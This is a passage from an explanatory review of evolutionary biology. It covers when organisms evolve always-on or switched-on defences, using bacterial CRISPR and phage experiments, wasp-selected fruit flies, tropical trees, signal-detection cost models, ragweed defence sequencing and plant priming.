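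In a second experiment, Watson and colleagues varied the starting dose of phages and the amount of glucose. At first, more phages led to more CRISPR immunity, the switched-on defence, which is the opposite of the simple prediction. One day after infection, 9% of the bacteria had CRISPR immunity at a dose of ten phages per millilitre, 59% at a thousand and 64% at a billion. More glucose also led to more CRISPR immunity on the first day, because it produced denser populations of bacteria, in which phages spread faster.

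By the third day, a higher starting dose of phage slightly reduced the chance that a bacterium had CRISPR immunity. Surface mutants made up about half the population in the cultures with the greatest exposure, while CRISPR cells still dominated where exposure was lower. Phages help CRISPR immunity early by supplying the DNA for new spacers, but harm it later by repeatedly infecting the immune cells.

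The first defence to spread may later be replaced. In the 30-day experiment, surface mutants displaced CRISPR cells that had already become common, and the bacteria in the immigration experiment switched too. In both cases, something kept the phages abundant. If phages die out soon after the first defence spreads, there is little selection for a change, and the population may keep a defence that would have been replaced had the phages persisted.

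### Other species, other phages

In most of these experiments, *P. aeruginosa* grew alone. Alseth and colleagues added three other species of bacteria that infect people but that DMS3vir cannot infect. With these species present, more of the *P. aeruginosa* evolved CRISPR immunity, and the starting dose of phages did not affect the proportion that did.

When the researchers grew CRISPR-immune bacteria and surface mutants together among the other species, the CRISPR bacteria did better at every phage dose. Losing a working pilus evidently harms a bacterium more when it has to compete with its neighbours. The researchers had expected competition to favour CRISPR by keeping *P. aeruginosa*, and therefore its phages, scarce, but the size of the phage outbreak did not match the amount of CRISPR that evolved.

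In the example above, if competition tripled *c* from 0.1 to 0.3, the break-even rate would rise from 5 to 15 phages per hour. An attack rate that favours always-on defence in a pure culture could then favour CRISPR in a mixed one. The prediction may still hold at some higher attack rate, but a population may never be attacked that often.

This could help explain why bacteria in the laboratory usually resist phages by changing their surface, even though about half of all bacterial species carry CRISPR. *Mucin induces CRISPR-Cas defense in an opportunistic pathogen* (Almeida, Hoikkala and colleagues, 2022) reports signs that more natural conditions favour CRISPR in a fish pathogen too. Over 16 weeks, the bacteria acquired many more spacers when the researchers added mucin, the main protein in mucus. In a nutrient-poor medium with mucin, more than 60% of colonies gained at least one. Adding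 a competing bacterium increased the number further.

DMS3vir may also be an unusual phage. Researchers engineered it from a phage that can lie dormant in a bacterium's genome, removing that ability. In *Resistance mutation supply modulates the benefit of CRISPR immunity against virulent phages*, Wright, Lovell and colleagues (2026) tested 26 phages, nearly all natural. They used each phage alone and in every possible pair, against bacteria with working CRISPR and against otherwise identical bacteria with CRISPR disabled. With 24 cultures for each of the 351 treatments, they could detect even rare cases in which bacteria survived.

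CRISPR helped on average, but its effect ranged from beneficial to slightly harmful depending on the phage. As the researchers expected, it protected well against one phage for which the bacteria already carried a matching spacer, and made no difference against another that encloses its DNA in a protein shell. These known mechanisms did not explain the variation among the other phages.

Wright and colleagues then compared eight closely related phages that bind to lipopolysaccharide on the cell surface. Surface mutants resistant to some of these phages arose readily, and CRISPR made no difference to how often the bacteria escaped them. Mutants resistant to the other phages were rare, and CRISPR allowed a few more cultures to survive. The two groups of phages differ at the tip of the fibre that grips the cell. They appear to bind to different parts of the lipopolysaccharide, so different sets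 of mutations give resistance.

The benefit of CRISPR thus depended on how easily the bacteria could evolve the alternative. The researchers compared different phages, not different rates of attack, so they did not test whether frequent attack favours surface changes. They did show that the first result may not apply to other phages, because the frequency of attack can have little effect on which defence evolves when one of the two barely works. The bacteria in this experiment acquired no new spacers, although they readily acquire them against DMS3vir.

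Surveys of natural microbial communities, cited by Wright and colleagues, find more CRISPR where viruses are more abundant. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the surveys don't separate the number of attacks from the variety of attackers. A community with many viruses may also contain many kinds of virus, which could favour CRISPR. A bacterium can store spacers against several kinds of phage, while a surface change blocks only the phages that use that part of the surface.

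### Flies that wasps attack in every generation

The bacteria can evolve either of two unrelated defences. Fruit flies provide a different kind of test, because a single defence can evolve from being switched on in response to an attack to being always on. A fly larva kills the egg of a parasitoid wasp by turning some of its blood cells into lamellocytes, large flat cells that wrap the egg in layers, and sealing the capsule with melanin.

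*Constitutive activation of cellular immunity underlies the evolution of resistance to infection* (Leitão and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with six populations of 200 flies, founded from the offspring of 377 wild females. In three populations, the researchers exposed the larvae to the parasitic wasp *Leptopilina boulardi* in every generation and bred only from flies that had killed the parasite. They kept the other three without wasps. After 33 generations, 76% of flies from the exposed populations survived an infection, compared with 10% of flies from the unexposed populations.

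The immune response of the selected flies had itself become more active. Researchers tested this by injecting larvae with a droplet of paraffin oil, which does not suppress the immune system. About half of the selected larvae enclosed the droplet in a capsule, while the unselected larvae hardly reacted. Lower sensitivity to the substances with which the wasp suppresses the flies' immune system could not explain this difference.

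They then measured gene activity in 19,344 individual blood cells from larvae with and without an infection. Infection changed the activity of many genes in unselected flies, and in selected flies the same genes had already changed in the same direction before any wasp attacked. Uninfected selected larvae had three to five times as many immature lamellocytes as uninfected larvae from the other populations.

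After an infection, however, the two groups had similar numbers of these immature cells. The selected flies had evolved to complete the early steps of the blood cell response before infection, not to produce a larger response. The last step, in which the cells become large and flat, still happened mostly after infection. Earlier selection experiments found that resistant larvae compete poorly when food is short, so keeping these cells ready probably puts larvae at a disadvantage even when they are not infected.

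In *The evolution of constitutively active humoral immune defenses in Drosophila populations*, Zhou, Arunkumar and colleagues (2024) studied the same populations after about 60 generations. They examined the fat body, a liver-like organ that releases immune proteins into the blood. Many of the genes that infection normally switches on in this organ were already partly active in uninfected selected larvae. Infection raised their activity further, above the level in infected control larvae, so both the always-on and the switched-on parts of the defence had grown.

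The always-on and switched-on parts of this defence may depend on each other. A signal from immature lamellocytes, a type of blood cell, activates muscles that help the larva form a capsule. After infection, the researchers saw this activation only in flies from the selected populations. Zhou and colleagues suggest that having these cells ready allows the muscles to respond. If so, an organism can't always replace a switched-on defence with an always-on one, although many of the models assume it can, because the switched-on defence may need the always-on one to work.

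Immune genes in the fat body were also more active in the selected flies two hours after an attack, but the difference had largely disappeared by 12 hours. The researchers describe this as a faster response. However, they measured activity relative to uninfected control flies, so part of the early difference must have been present before the attack. This may matter little to a larva, since a faster response and higher activity beforehand would both shorten the time until its defence works.

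The change is inherited. After about 100 generations of selection, Zhou and colleagues bred one population without wasps for five more generations, and it still killed wasp eggs at a high rate. This rules out a temporary effect of the parents' exposure. The defence could still be mildly costly, because five generations may be too few for natural selection to remove it.

### Tropical trees with many herbivores

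Trees live too long for experiments like these. Bixenmann, Coley and colleagues (2016), in *High herbivore pressure favors constitutive over induced defense*, instead asked whether trees that already face heavy attack still switch on much extra defence. They studied saplings of four species of *Inga*, a common group of rainforest trees, on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. A young *Inga* leaf typically loses more than a quarter of its area during the few weeks it takes to grow, so even a day's delay in switching on defences could lead to substantial damage.

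The researchers put caterpillars on some saplings and kept others free of them, then measured the defensive chemicals in 105 plants. Over five to nine days, the caterpillars ate an average of 27% of the young leaves they were placed on, while protected leaves lost 0.05%.

| Defence | Response to caterpillars |
|---|---|
| Phenolics, in two species with slow-growing leaves | None |
| Phenolics, in two species with fast-growing leaves | Increases of 21% and 33% |
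| Saponins, in the two species that contain them | None |
| Tyrosine, in the one species with toxic amounts | Increase of 97%, from 3.7% to 7.3% of dry weight |

Bixenmann and colleagues conclude that constant attack has favoured always-on defence. The saponins and the phenolics of the slow-growing leaves fit this conclusion well. The tyrosine does not, because the plant nearly doubled it, and tyrosine halves a caterpillar's growth when it makes up 3.8% of dry weight. The rises in phenolics are also within the 10–60% that most studies of temperate trees report, although those studies measured mature leaves.

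Despite the paper's title, the experiment included no trees that evolved under low herbivore pressure. The researchers controlled how many caterpillars a sapling met, which shows how strongly it responds but not why its species evolved that response. They also discuss other explanations. Defensive chemicals already make up about half the dry weight of a young leaf, and adding more might poison the plant. Plants can recycle tyrosine once a leaf has toughened, but phenolics and saponins may be hard to break down, so a plant that made more of them could be left with chemicals it no longer needs.

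Comparing the four species comes closest to comparing high and low risk. Herbivores found 38% of slow-growing young leaves but only 29% of fast-growing ones, and only the species with fast-growing leaves increased their phenolics. This fits the theory's prediction. But a fast-growing leaf is vulnerable for less than two weeks, which leaves less time for a switched-on defence to be useful. With only two species in each group, any other difference between the groups could explain the result.

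### Which experiments vary the rate of attack?

| Study | What the researchers varied | What else differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westra and colleagues | Nutrients and phage exposure | With nutrients, the number of cell divisions | More surface resistance at high exposure |
| Chabas and colleagues | Arrival of susceptible bacteria | The supply of bacteria that could become resistant | A switch from CRISPR to surface resistance |
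| Watson and colleagues | Starting phages, glucose and starting bacteria | With more phages, the supply of new spacers | More CRISPR at first, then more surface resistance at the highest exposures |
| Alseth and colleagues, competition tests | Phage dose, with and without other species | Little, because both defences were already present | CRISPR's advantage disappeared at high doses, but only without other species |
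| Leitão and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues | Wasps in every generation or in none | Which flies were allowed to breed | Early steps of the defence became always-on |
| Bixenmann and colleagues | Caterpillars on living saplings | No contrast in evolutionary history | Little extra defence, apart from tyrosine |

The competition tests best isolate the effect of attack rate, and they support the prediction under conditions where *P. aeruginosa* grows alone. But when the always-on defence had a higher cost, the effect disappeared across the whole range of doses. Both findings fit the break-even formula, in which the frequency of attack matters only relative to the costs.

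The fly experiments extend the prediction to an animal, with three replicate populations in each group. But the researchers bred only from flies that had defeated a wasp, so any inherited change that improved survival could spread, almost regardless of how much it harmed the flies in other ways. Wild flies that escape attack can breed too, and they would benefit from not having spent resources on a defence. The experiment shows that constant attack can make part of a switched-on defence permanent, but not how frequent attacks must be before that happens.

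More frequent attack therefore tends to favour always-on defence when both kinds of defence work and their costs stay the same. The evidence does not support using how often species are attacked to predict which have the most always-on defence. A closer test would expose some fly populations to wasps in every generation and others in one generation out of two, five or ten, while allowing unattacked flies to breed. Researchers could then see whether the always-on cells appear above some frequency of attack, and whether that threshold rises when food is scarce and the cells cost more to maintain.

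## How strong a signal should switch a defence on, and how strong should the first response be?

Most of the models so far assume that an organism knows when it is under attack. Real organisms have to rely on signs, such as a fragment of cell wall or a noise in the grass, and harmless things can produce similar signs. An organism that responds to weak signs has many false alarms, and one that waits for strong signs misses attacks or responds late. Unless it gets better at telling attacks from harmless things, reducing one kind of error increases the other.

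### When does a response pay?

Suppose a sign leaves a probability *q* that an attack is under way. A response costs *C* whether or not the attack is real. Doing nothing costs *H* if the attack is real and nothing otherwise, so it costs *qH* on average. The response is worthwhile when *C* is less than *qH*, or

*q* > *C*/*H*.

If the response prevents only part of the loss, *H* is the part it prevents. For example, a response that costs 2 units and cuts the loss from 100 to 60 is worthwhile when the probability of attack is above 2/40, or 5%.

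In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) applies the rule to an animal that hears a noise a lion might have made. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and staying means losing 10,000 if the lion is there, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. At exactly 1%, an average of 99 in 100 noises come from something harmless. Fleeing from all 100 uses 10,000 calories, the same as the loss from one lion attack. At any higher chance, fleeing every time loses fewer calories on average than staying, even if most flights are needless.

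The name comes from household alarms. Johnson (2013) explains that smoke alarms go off when someone burns toast because the detector may not be able to distinguish burnt toast from a house fire, and missing a real fire is a much worse error than sounding a false alarm.

Nesse's conclusion that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms is true only for noises right at the threshold. The animal also flees from louder noises, which are more likely to come from a lion, so fewer of those flights are needless. The overall share of false alarms depends on how common real danger is and how well the signs distinguish it from everything else.

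Whether an animal should respond to a sign of danger depends partly on how common the danger is, because the sign only changes the odds that existed before it. If lions are near on 1% of occasions, the odds of a lion are 1 to 99. A noise that is ten times as likely when a lion is near as when none is raises those odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%, and the animal should flee. If lions were a hundred times rarer, the probability after the same noise would be only about 0.1%, and the animal should stay.

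In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse calculates the best threshold for several cases. He assumes that signal strength follows two bell curves of equal width, one for danger and one for harmless causes. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, measures how easy it is to tell danger from harmless causes.

| Loss prevented, as a multiple of the response's cost | Share of signs that come from danger | Distance between the curves | Dangers that trigger a response | Harmless signs that trigger a response | False alarms as a share of all responses |
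|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 98.6% | 57.9% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 99.9996% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2 | 99.96% | 91.3% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 4 | 99.93% | About 21% | 65% |

Two of Nesse's calculations need correcting. In the first row, he uses a cut-off of 1/11, but his own rule gives 1/9, which would change the last three figures to about 98%, 54% and 35%. In the last row, his figure of 65% is possible only if the share of harmless signs that trigger a response falls from 91% to about 21%. A better detector, with twice the distance between the curves, therefore helps a great deal, though Nesse writes that it helps only a little and leaves the response to harmless signs unchanged.

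The smoke detector principle is a sound argument about costs, but Nesse reports that he could find no measurements of how much the two kinds of sign overlap in any biological defence. Without those measurements or an independent estimate of the costs, researchers can explain almost any number of false alarms as optimal after the fact.

### When a false alarm is dangerous

Fleeing needlessly uses a little of an animal's energy, but a needless immune response can damage its tissues. An immune system that mistakes the body's molecules for a parasite's can go on attacking them for years. The principle predicts many false alarms only when the response does little harm compared with the loss it prevents, which is not always true of immune responses.

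In immunology, sensitivity is the probability of responding when there is an infection, and specificity is the probability of not responding when there is none. *Optimal immune specificity at the intersection of host life history* builds on a model by Metcalf and colleagues in which the molecular signatures of host and parasite overlap, so a host can gain sensitivity only by losing specificity.

In that model, the best sensitivity rises with the risk of dying from infection and falls with the risk of dying from the immune response, as the *C*/*H* rule suggests. It is also lower in longer-lived hosts, all else being equal, perhaps because self-attack has more time to do harm. The model also predicts that sensitivity should decline late in life, so weaker immunity in old animals may not be entirely due to decay.

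The timing of infections matters too. Cape buffalo in their first year have mostly tick-borne parasites, while sexually transmitted infections threaten only mature hosts. *Optimal immune specificity* concludes that lifespan and patterns of infection interact strongly, so both are needed to predict how sensitive a host should be.

According to *Schedule and magnitude of reproductive investment under immune trade-offs explains sex differences*, a host that is worse at telling parasites from its own cells should become less sensitive if its immune responses are harmful enough compared with infection, and more sensitive otherwise. The paper offers this reduced sensitivity as an explanation for weaker immunity in male mammals, which may invest less in telling parasites from their own cells.

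Plants have the same problem. The receptors that their R genes encode often recognise only particular strains of a microbe. *Specific and Non-specific Defense against Parasitic Attack* (Frank, 2000) suggests that some plants may resist every strain by responding to a weaker signal, and that this may cause frequent false alarms. Such false alarms may partly explain why carrying *RPM1* harms *Arabidopsis* even when no microbe is attacking.

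In people, the most feared excessive immune response is a cytokine storm, in which immune signalling proteins reach levels that injure the patient. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* cites an argument by Nesse and Schulkin that inflammation does little harm compared with an inadequate response, so we should expect some excess. But the article also suggests that truly excessive responses may be rarer than doctors think. Apart from corticosteroids in adults with severe COVID-19, drugs that modify the immune response in sepsis and severe viral infections have mostly been useless or harmful. This evidence is indirect, because a drug can also fail by acting too late or on the wrong part of the response.

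### What errors do to the break-even probability

In the base example, the always-on defence costs 10 units and the switched-on one, with a perfect detector, costs 1 + 50*p*, where *p* is the chance of an attack in a given period. The two break even when *p* is 18%. Now suppose the detector gives a false alarm in 2% of periods without an attack and misses 5% of attacks. Suppose also that the attacker is more dangerous, so that a missed attack costs 500 units, compared with the 100 that the earlier attacker cost an undefended organism.

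| Event | Probability | Cost on top of standby |
|---|---|---|
| No attack and no response | 0.98(1 − *p*) | 0 |
| False alarm | 0.02(1 − *p*) | 20 |
| Attack and response | 0.95*p* | 50 |
| Missed attack | 0.05*p* | 500 |

With 1 unit for standby, the average cost is

1 + 0.4(1 − *p*) + 47.5*p* + 25*p* = 1.4 + 72.1*p*.

This equals 10 when *p* is about 12%, so detection errors lower the break-even probability from 18% to 12%. Most of the change comes from misses, since the break-even would be 17% with false alarms alone and still 12% with misses alone.

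Missed attacks are a reason to keep a defence always on only if that defence stops them, as this result assumes. If the always-on defence also failed against 5% of attacks, at 500 units each, the break-even would return to 18%.

The organism could also make its detector more sensitive. By the *C*/*H* rule, it should respond to any sign that raises the chance of attack above about 4%, because the response costs 20 units and prevents 470 of the 500 units of loss. (The other 30 are the damage done before the response works.) If a lower threshold halved the misses to 2.5% but tripled the false alarms to 6%, the average cost at an attack probability of 10% would fall from 8.6 to 8.2 units.

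### When alarms keep coming

The threshold can change with experience. If a sign of danger keeps appearing and nothing bad follows, an animal can safely become less responsive to it, and Nesse counts habituation as an example. After a real attack, the animal should respond more readily, because one attack suggests that more may come. This adjustment can go wrong if the animal treats its own false alarms as evidence of danger. Nesse suggests that panic disorder works this way, with each panic attack lowering the threshold for the next.

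However, more danger does not always justify a lower threshold. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, point out that the standard rule applies to a single decision, whereas most animals face the same choice repeatedly. In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy per time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it runs out of energy or forages while a predator is present, and it must store ten units to reproduce.

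When the researchers raised the chance of a predator from 5% to 20% per step, the best strategy was to ignore more of the weak signs. An animal that flees today must make up the lost energy later, when it is just as likely to meet a predator. If predators are rare, it can flee from every suspicious noise and still make up the energy, but if they are common, it would starve by fleeing every time.

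The reversal occurs only if the danger persists and responding uses up something the animal will need later. If the danger is likely to pass soon, waiting is sensible. When the model also included other causes of death, which the animal could escape only by growing up faster, the best threshold first fell as predators became more common, as in the standard theory, and then rose.

Trimmer and colleagues modelled fleeing, and nobody seems to have tested their prediction for immune responses. Starving bumblebees are in a similar position but apparently don't weaken their defences, so the analogy may not hold even for them.

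### How strong should the response be?

The calculations above treat a response as all or nothing, which suits vomiting or flight, but fever, coughing and the production of defensive chemicals vary in strength. In Frank's earlier model, the best choice was a full response or none. However, an intermediate strength can be best if each extra unit of defence prevents less harm than the last.

Nesse gives an example in which a defence of strength *s* costs 0.05*s* and leaves harm of 1/(*s* + 0.1). The sum of cost and harm is lowest, at about 0.44, when *s* is about 4.4. A response three units too weak raises the sum to 0.75, while one three units too strong raises it only to 0.50. An organism that can't judge the right strength exactly should therefore aim somewhat too high.

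However, if a strong response is itself dangerous, it is safer for the response to be somewhat too weak than too strong. Nesse's examples are fever, which can cause seizures above a certain temperature, and diarrhoea, which can kill through loss of fluid.

An organism with several defences also has to choose which to use first. Suppose one costs 1 unit, another costs 5, and each prevents a tenth of the expected loss. The first is worthwhile once the expected loss passes 10 units, and the second only once it passes 50. So as an attack gets worse, the cheaper defence should switch on well before the costlier one, which biologists call the cheaper-first hypothesis.

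### The ragweed experiments

Wan, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this hypothesis on common ragweed, an annual plant, in *Plants respond to herbivory through sequential induction of cheaper defenses*. Earlier studies had found that plants switch on different defences at different levels of damage. In one acacia, for example, cyanide rose steadily with browsing, while spines grew longer only after heavier damage. But few studies had checked whether the order in which plants switch on defences matched the costs of those defences, and nearly all the direct support for the hypothesis came from animals.

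The researchers chose six traits. They expected three small molecules, chlorogenic acid, kaempferol and rutin, to use few of the plant's resources. They expected tannins and lignin, which are large molecules, and trichomes, which are hairs on the leaf, to use more because a plant can't easily recycle them.

First they checked that all six traits work as defences. They took a pair of leaves from each plant, measured the traits in one and gave the other to an insect. They used a caterpillar, a leaf beetle and a grasshopper, with 72 plants for each. Chlorogenic acid worked against all three insects and kaempferol only against the caterpillar. Each trait still reduced feeding or growth in at least one insect after they allowed for the other traits.

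To estimate the costs, they grew 1,200 plants from 12 populations in a greenhouse without herbivores and weighed them after seven weeks. Plants with more of the three small molecules weighed no less than others, but plants with more tannins, lignin or trichomes weighed less. A ninefold difference in trichome density was associated with a nearly 50% difference in weight.

In the main experiment, the researchers used 12 insect species: four beetles, four caterpillars, and four grasshoppers or their relatives. They put one species on each plant at one of seven densities, so that damage ranged from none to complete loss of the leaves. They used 18 plants for each combination of species and density, or 1,512 in total. The insects fed for two days, and about ten days later the researchers measured the traits in newly grown leaves.

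| Trait | Link with plant weight | Damage at which it began to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorogenic acid, kaempferol, rutin | None detected | Just above zero |
| Tannins, lignin, trichomes | Lower weight | 29.4–52.5% of leaf area, depending on trait and insect |

Whenever an insect triggered a trait, the trait followed this pattern. Only trichomes responded to all 12 species. No beetle triggered rutin, and grasshoppers and their relatives seldom triggered tannins. In the first experiment, rutin had not worked against the leaf beetle, and tannins had not worked against the grasshopper. Ragweed may therefore be able to recognise an attacker and avoid making defences that don't work against it.

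The agreement across 12 insects is strong evidence that the two groups of traits switch on at different levels of damage, but the evidence that cost is the reason is weaker. Wan and colleagues estimated costs from correlations between a trait's normal level and the plant's weight, and they note that these correlations may not be genetic. A plant that grows poorly for some other reason might have smaller leaves with denser hairs, which would look like a cost of hairs. They also had no seed counts, because they harvested the plants before flowering to keep the allergenic pollen from spreading.

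The researchers considered two other explanations for the order. The first is that hairs and large molecules take longer to build, which they rule out because all the plants had the same time to respond. That makes speed an unlikely cause of such sharp thresholds, though a slow-building trait might still have been too faint to measure after light damage. The second is that plants use their most effective defences first. The traits that came on early did tend to work better against the grasshopper (*p* = 0.054), but not against the other two insects.

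A harder problem is that the low-cost traits are all small molecules and the high-cost ones are all polymers or hairs, so any other difference between these groups could also explain the pattern. The main experiment also used only one population, which the researchers chose because its costs matched those in 7 of the 12 populations. Repeating it with one of the other five would be a better test, because if cost determines the order in which plants switch on their defences, plants with different costs should follow a different order.

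The experiment also compared plants with different amounts of damage and measured each plant only once, so it did not show whether individual plants start with defences that use few resources and later add ones that use more.

If ragweed does use its low-cost defences first, it can tolerate more false alarms, because making a little more rutin after a minor injury wastes less than covering new leaves in hairs. By the *C*/*H* rule, a low cost justifies responding to a weaker sign, provided that the defence prevents enough of the damage.

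### Preparing without responding

Priming is another way to respond to a weak sign using few resources. A primed plant changes in ways that let it respond faster or more strongly if an attack comes, without mounting its defence beforehand. The sign may be a brief infection, a dose of a chemical or the scent of a damaged neighbouring plant.

Beta-aminobutyric acid (BABA) is a compound that researchers use to prime plants. According to *Chemical priming of plant defense responses to pathogen attacks*, BABA alone does not switch on *PR1*, a standard defence gene in *Arabidopsis*, but it makes the gene respond more strongly when a pathogen arrives. At higher doses, BABA tends to activate defences directly.

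*Costs and benefits of priming for defense in Arabidopsis* (van Hulten, Pelser and colleagues, 2006) compares priming with a full response. Without disease, plants primed with low doses of BABA grew slightly more slowly than untreated plants but made as many seeds. When the researchers switched defences on with high doses of BABA or another chemical, the plants lost much more growth and made fewer seeds.

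The treatments did not affect a mutant that cannot respond to the defence hormone salicylic acid, so these losses came from the defence and not from the chemicals being toxic. Two other mutants showed the same ranking without any chemical. The mutant that is always primed did only slightly worse than ordinary plants, and considerably better than the mutant whose defences are always active.

When the researchers infected the plants with a bacterium or a mildew-like parasite, priming protected them almost as well as a full response. The primed plants had higher fitness than both untreated plants and those with active defences.

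"Slightly" may understate the cost of priming. Douma, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017) report in *When does it pay off to prime for defense?* that, in the same experiments, priming lowered the relative growth rate by up to 27%, compared with 39–44% for a full response. They expect the cost to be higher among competing plants, because a plant that falls behind early gets less light and falls further behind.

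In the base example, suppose the probability of attack after a cue is *q*, and priming costs 2 units but cuts the damage during the delay from 30 to 10. On average, waiting costs 50*q* and priming costs 2 + 30*q*. A full response before the attack costs 20 and, if it is ready in time, prevents all the damage. The plant should therefore wait when *q* is below 10%, prime between 10% and 60%, and respond fully at once above 60%. Without the option of priming, it should respond fully at once above 40%, so priming lets it act on weaker cues but also means a full response needs stronger evidence.

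Other studies disagree about how much priming costs. Ahmad (2011) found natural genetic differences in priming among *Arabidopsis* plants, and none of the genetic regions responsible affected growth. *Defence priming in Arabidopsis* lists experiments on tomato, cucumber and Norway spruce in which treated plants suffered less from attackers and grew as well as untreated ones.

*Costs of plant defense priming* reports a cost of priming in a field experiment on tall goldenrod, which spreads by underground stems called rhizomes. The researchers exposed plants to the scent of male gall flies, whose larvae live in swellings on the plant. The exposed plants grew larger shoots, at least where the researchers had not sprayed insecticide, but produced less rhizome by the end of the season. Measuring only shoot growth would have made priming look beneficial.

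The loss of rhizome was about half of what an earlier study found in plants with galls. By the *C*/*H* rule, even if priming prevented galls completely, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of a gall was above roughly 50%. This estimate combines two studies and ignores both the extra shoot growth and any protection against other insects, which were absent during the experiment.

Whether priming benefits a plant also depends on when the attack comes. Douma and colleagues simulated plants that need six days to build up a full defence, using some measurements from black mustard. If the insect arrives soon after the cue, the plant has little time to prepare. If it arrives much later, the plant has used resources to stay primed for days or is no longer primed. The best duration and strength of priming therefore depend on how often insects arrive, when they arrive and how fast they eat.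 Researchers have rarely measured how often insects arrive on individual plants, and Douma and colleagues report that nobody knows whether plants can tell from a cue how likely, how severe or how soon an attack will be.

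## What happens when attackers adapt to the detector?

A switched-on defence works only if the organism detects the attacker, so an attacker can escape it without becoming any harder to kill. It only has to avoid setting off the detector, or block the signal between the detector and the response. An always-on defence works even against an attacker that the organism never notices.

In the earlier example with detection errors, the always-on defence cost 10 units per period and a missed attack cost 500. With a detector that missed 5% of attacks, the break-even attack probability, *p*, was about 12%. If attackers change so that the detector misses 20%, the average cost of the switched-on defence rises from 1.4 + 72.1*p* to 1.4 + 139.6*p*, and the break-even falls to about 6%. An organism attacked in one period out of ten would then do better to keep its defence always on, although switching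 it on when needed was better before the attackers changed.

Attackers can also adapt to the effectors, the molecules or cells that kill them. Suppose the detector still misses 5% of attacks, but 15% of attackers can survive the effectors, whether these are always on or switched on by an alarm. A failed response adds its usual 20 units to the 500. Both defences now fail more often, but the break-even probability of attack rises only from about 12% to 13%. If 90% of attackers could survive the effectors, neither defence would be worth much. The organism would do best with no defence if the probability of attack was below about 5%, compared with 0.3% when the effectors always worked.

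### Parasites that escape the receptor

Kamiya and colleagues simulated both kinds of adaptation. Each host in their model has a receptor that detects parasites, two effectors that kill them, and a fourth protein that is always active. The receptor and the fourth protein can both activate the effectors, and the strength of each connection evolves. An effector can therefore be always on, switched on when the receptor detects a parasite, or a mix of the two.

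One effector is general and acts on every parasite with a strength of 0.2. The other is specific and acts with a strength of 1, but only on parasites that match it. Strings of ten binary digits represent the host's and the parasite's proteins. Two strings match if at least six digits agree, which happens about 38% of the time for random strings. The receptor can be general or specific in the same way. Parasites can escape only specific proteins, by changing their digits.

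A host's survival during an infection is

[(1 − *C*₀)(1 − *ν*e^(−*E*₀))]^*δ* × [(1 − *C*₁)(1 − *ν*e^(−*E*₁))]^(1−*δ*).

*C*₀ and *E*₀ are the cost and effectiveness of the always-on defence, *C*₁ and *E*₁ are their values once the response has started, and *δ* is the share of the infection that passes before it starts. The parasite's virulence, *ν*, is 0.99, so the first bracket is only 0.01 for a host with no always-on defence. However good the later response, the host's survival can't exceed 0.01^0.2, or 40%, if the delay takes up a fifth of the infection, or 2.5% if it takes up four fifths.

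The researchers simulated 2,000 hosts and 2,000 parasites evolving for 10,000 generations and averaged the results of 20 runs. When hosts had a general receptor and the general effector, they added always-on defence to switched-on defence only if they met parasites often, as in the earlier models.

Letting parasites adapt to the specific effector did not change this balance much. When every host met a parasite, hosts used the specific effector more than the general one, but the mix of always-on and switched-on activity was similar. When encounters were rare, selection on the effector was too weak to keep up with the parasites, and hosts hardly kept it on. Kamiya and colleagues conclude that hosts with useless effectors evolve to tolerate parasites, because an effector that no longer works costs just as much to keep on.

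When parasites adapted to a specific receptor, hosts did shift towards always-on defence. The shift was largest when immunity was costly and the delay short, because hosts then relied most on defences they switched on, and parasites gained most by escaping detection. The parasites became so diverse that the receptors could not recognise them all, and hosts compensated with more always-on defence. A longer delay had the opposite effect because parasites gained less from avoiding a late response, so they diversified less and the receptors detected more of them.

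This shift appeared only when parasites were common. When one host in five met a parasite, the receptors again evolved too slowly to keep up, but the hosts tolerated the undetected parasites instead of keeping a defence always on. As encounters became more frequent, the receptors improved with use, so switched-on defence increased along with always-on defence. The usual prediction that frequent attack raises the share of always-on defence is therefore less reliable when parasites can adapt to the receptor.

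Hosts in the model have few ways to respond. A specific receptor cannot evolve to recognise a wider range of parasites, and hosts can't accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses, because the model includes no harmless stimuli. On the other hand, the model gives hosts and parasites equal generation times, population sizes and mutation rates. Real parasites often evolve faster than their hosts, and Kamiya and colleagues expect this to make detection even less reliable.

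Coevolution may also affect how a host restrains its response. In the model from *How the Structure of Signaling Regulation Evolves*, a protein that restrains the response by acting on the receptor evolves only if the pathogen and the receptor are not coevolving. Restraints that act further along the signaling pathway evolve under most conditions.

### Parasites that block the signal

A parasite that sets off the receptor can still interfere with the proteins that carry the signal. In simulations from *Immune signaling networks* (2018), hosts facing such parasites evolved always-on defences even where switching defences on when needed would have been better in theory. Few networks of signalling proteins can both switch on a response and withstand interference. The networks that do both have many parallel pathways with few connections between them, and a population often has to pass through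 vulnerable networks before it evolves one of these.

*Parasites lead to evolution of robustness against gene loss* likewise reports that simulated networks evolve spare pathways when parasites interfere with them, and can lose those pathways once the parasites are gone. This happens either because the pathways are costly or because nothing maintains them when they are not needed. If they are costly, protecting the signal this way adds to the cost of keeping an inducible defence ready when there is no attack.

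Martin and Tate (2023), in *Pleiotropy promotes the evolution of inducible immune responses*, found one way that defences that switch on when needed can evolve despite this obstacle. Pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. In insects, for example, the Toll pathway helps lay out the embryo's body and fight bacteria and fungi. A mutation in such a gene that improved immunity might damage the embryo, so the gene can't evolve freely.

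In Martin and Tate's simulations, hosts begin with a detector, three signalling proteins and an effector. The parasite always activates the detector but also disrupts one signalling protein, and it can evolve to target a different one. The researchers ran 100 simulations of 500 generations at each infection risk (10%, 50% and 90%). Hosts without a shared gene mostly evolved always-on defence, even at 10% risk, where most models favour switching defence on only when needed. Martin and Tate suggest that rare parasites exert too little selection to produce a complicated network.

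They then gave the hosts a shared gene that always suppresses the effector as a side effect of its other function. At infection risks of 50% and 90%, many of these hosts evolved defences that were mostly switched on by infection, and on average they were fitter than hosts without the gene. Hosts that didn't counteract the suppression would have died of infection, so selection favoured connections that raise the effector's activity. These connections made it easier to evolve a defence that switches on when needed. Three other kinds of shared gene did not consistently have this effect.

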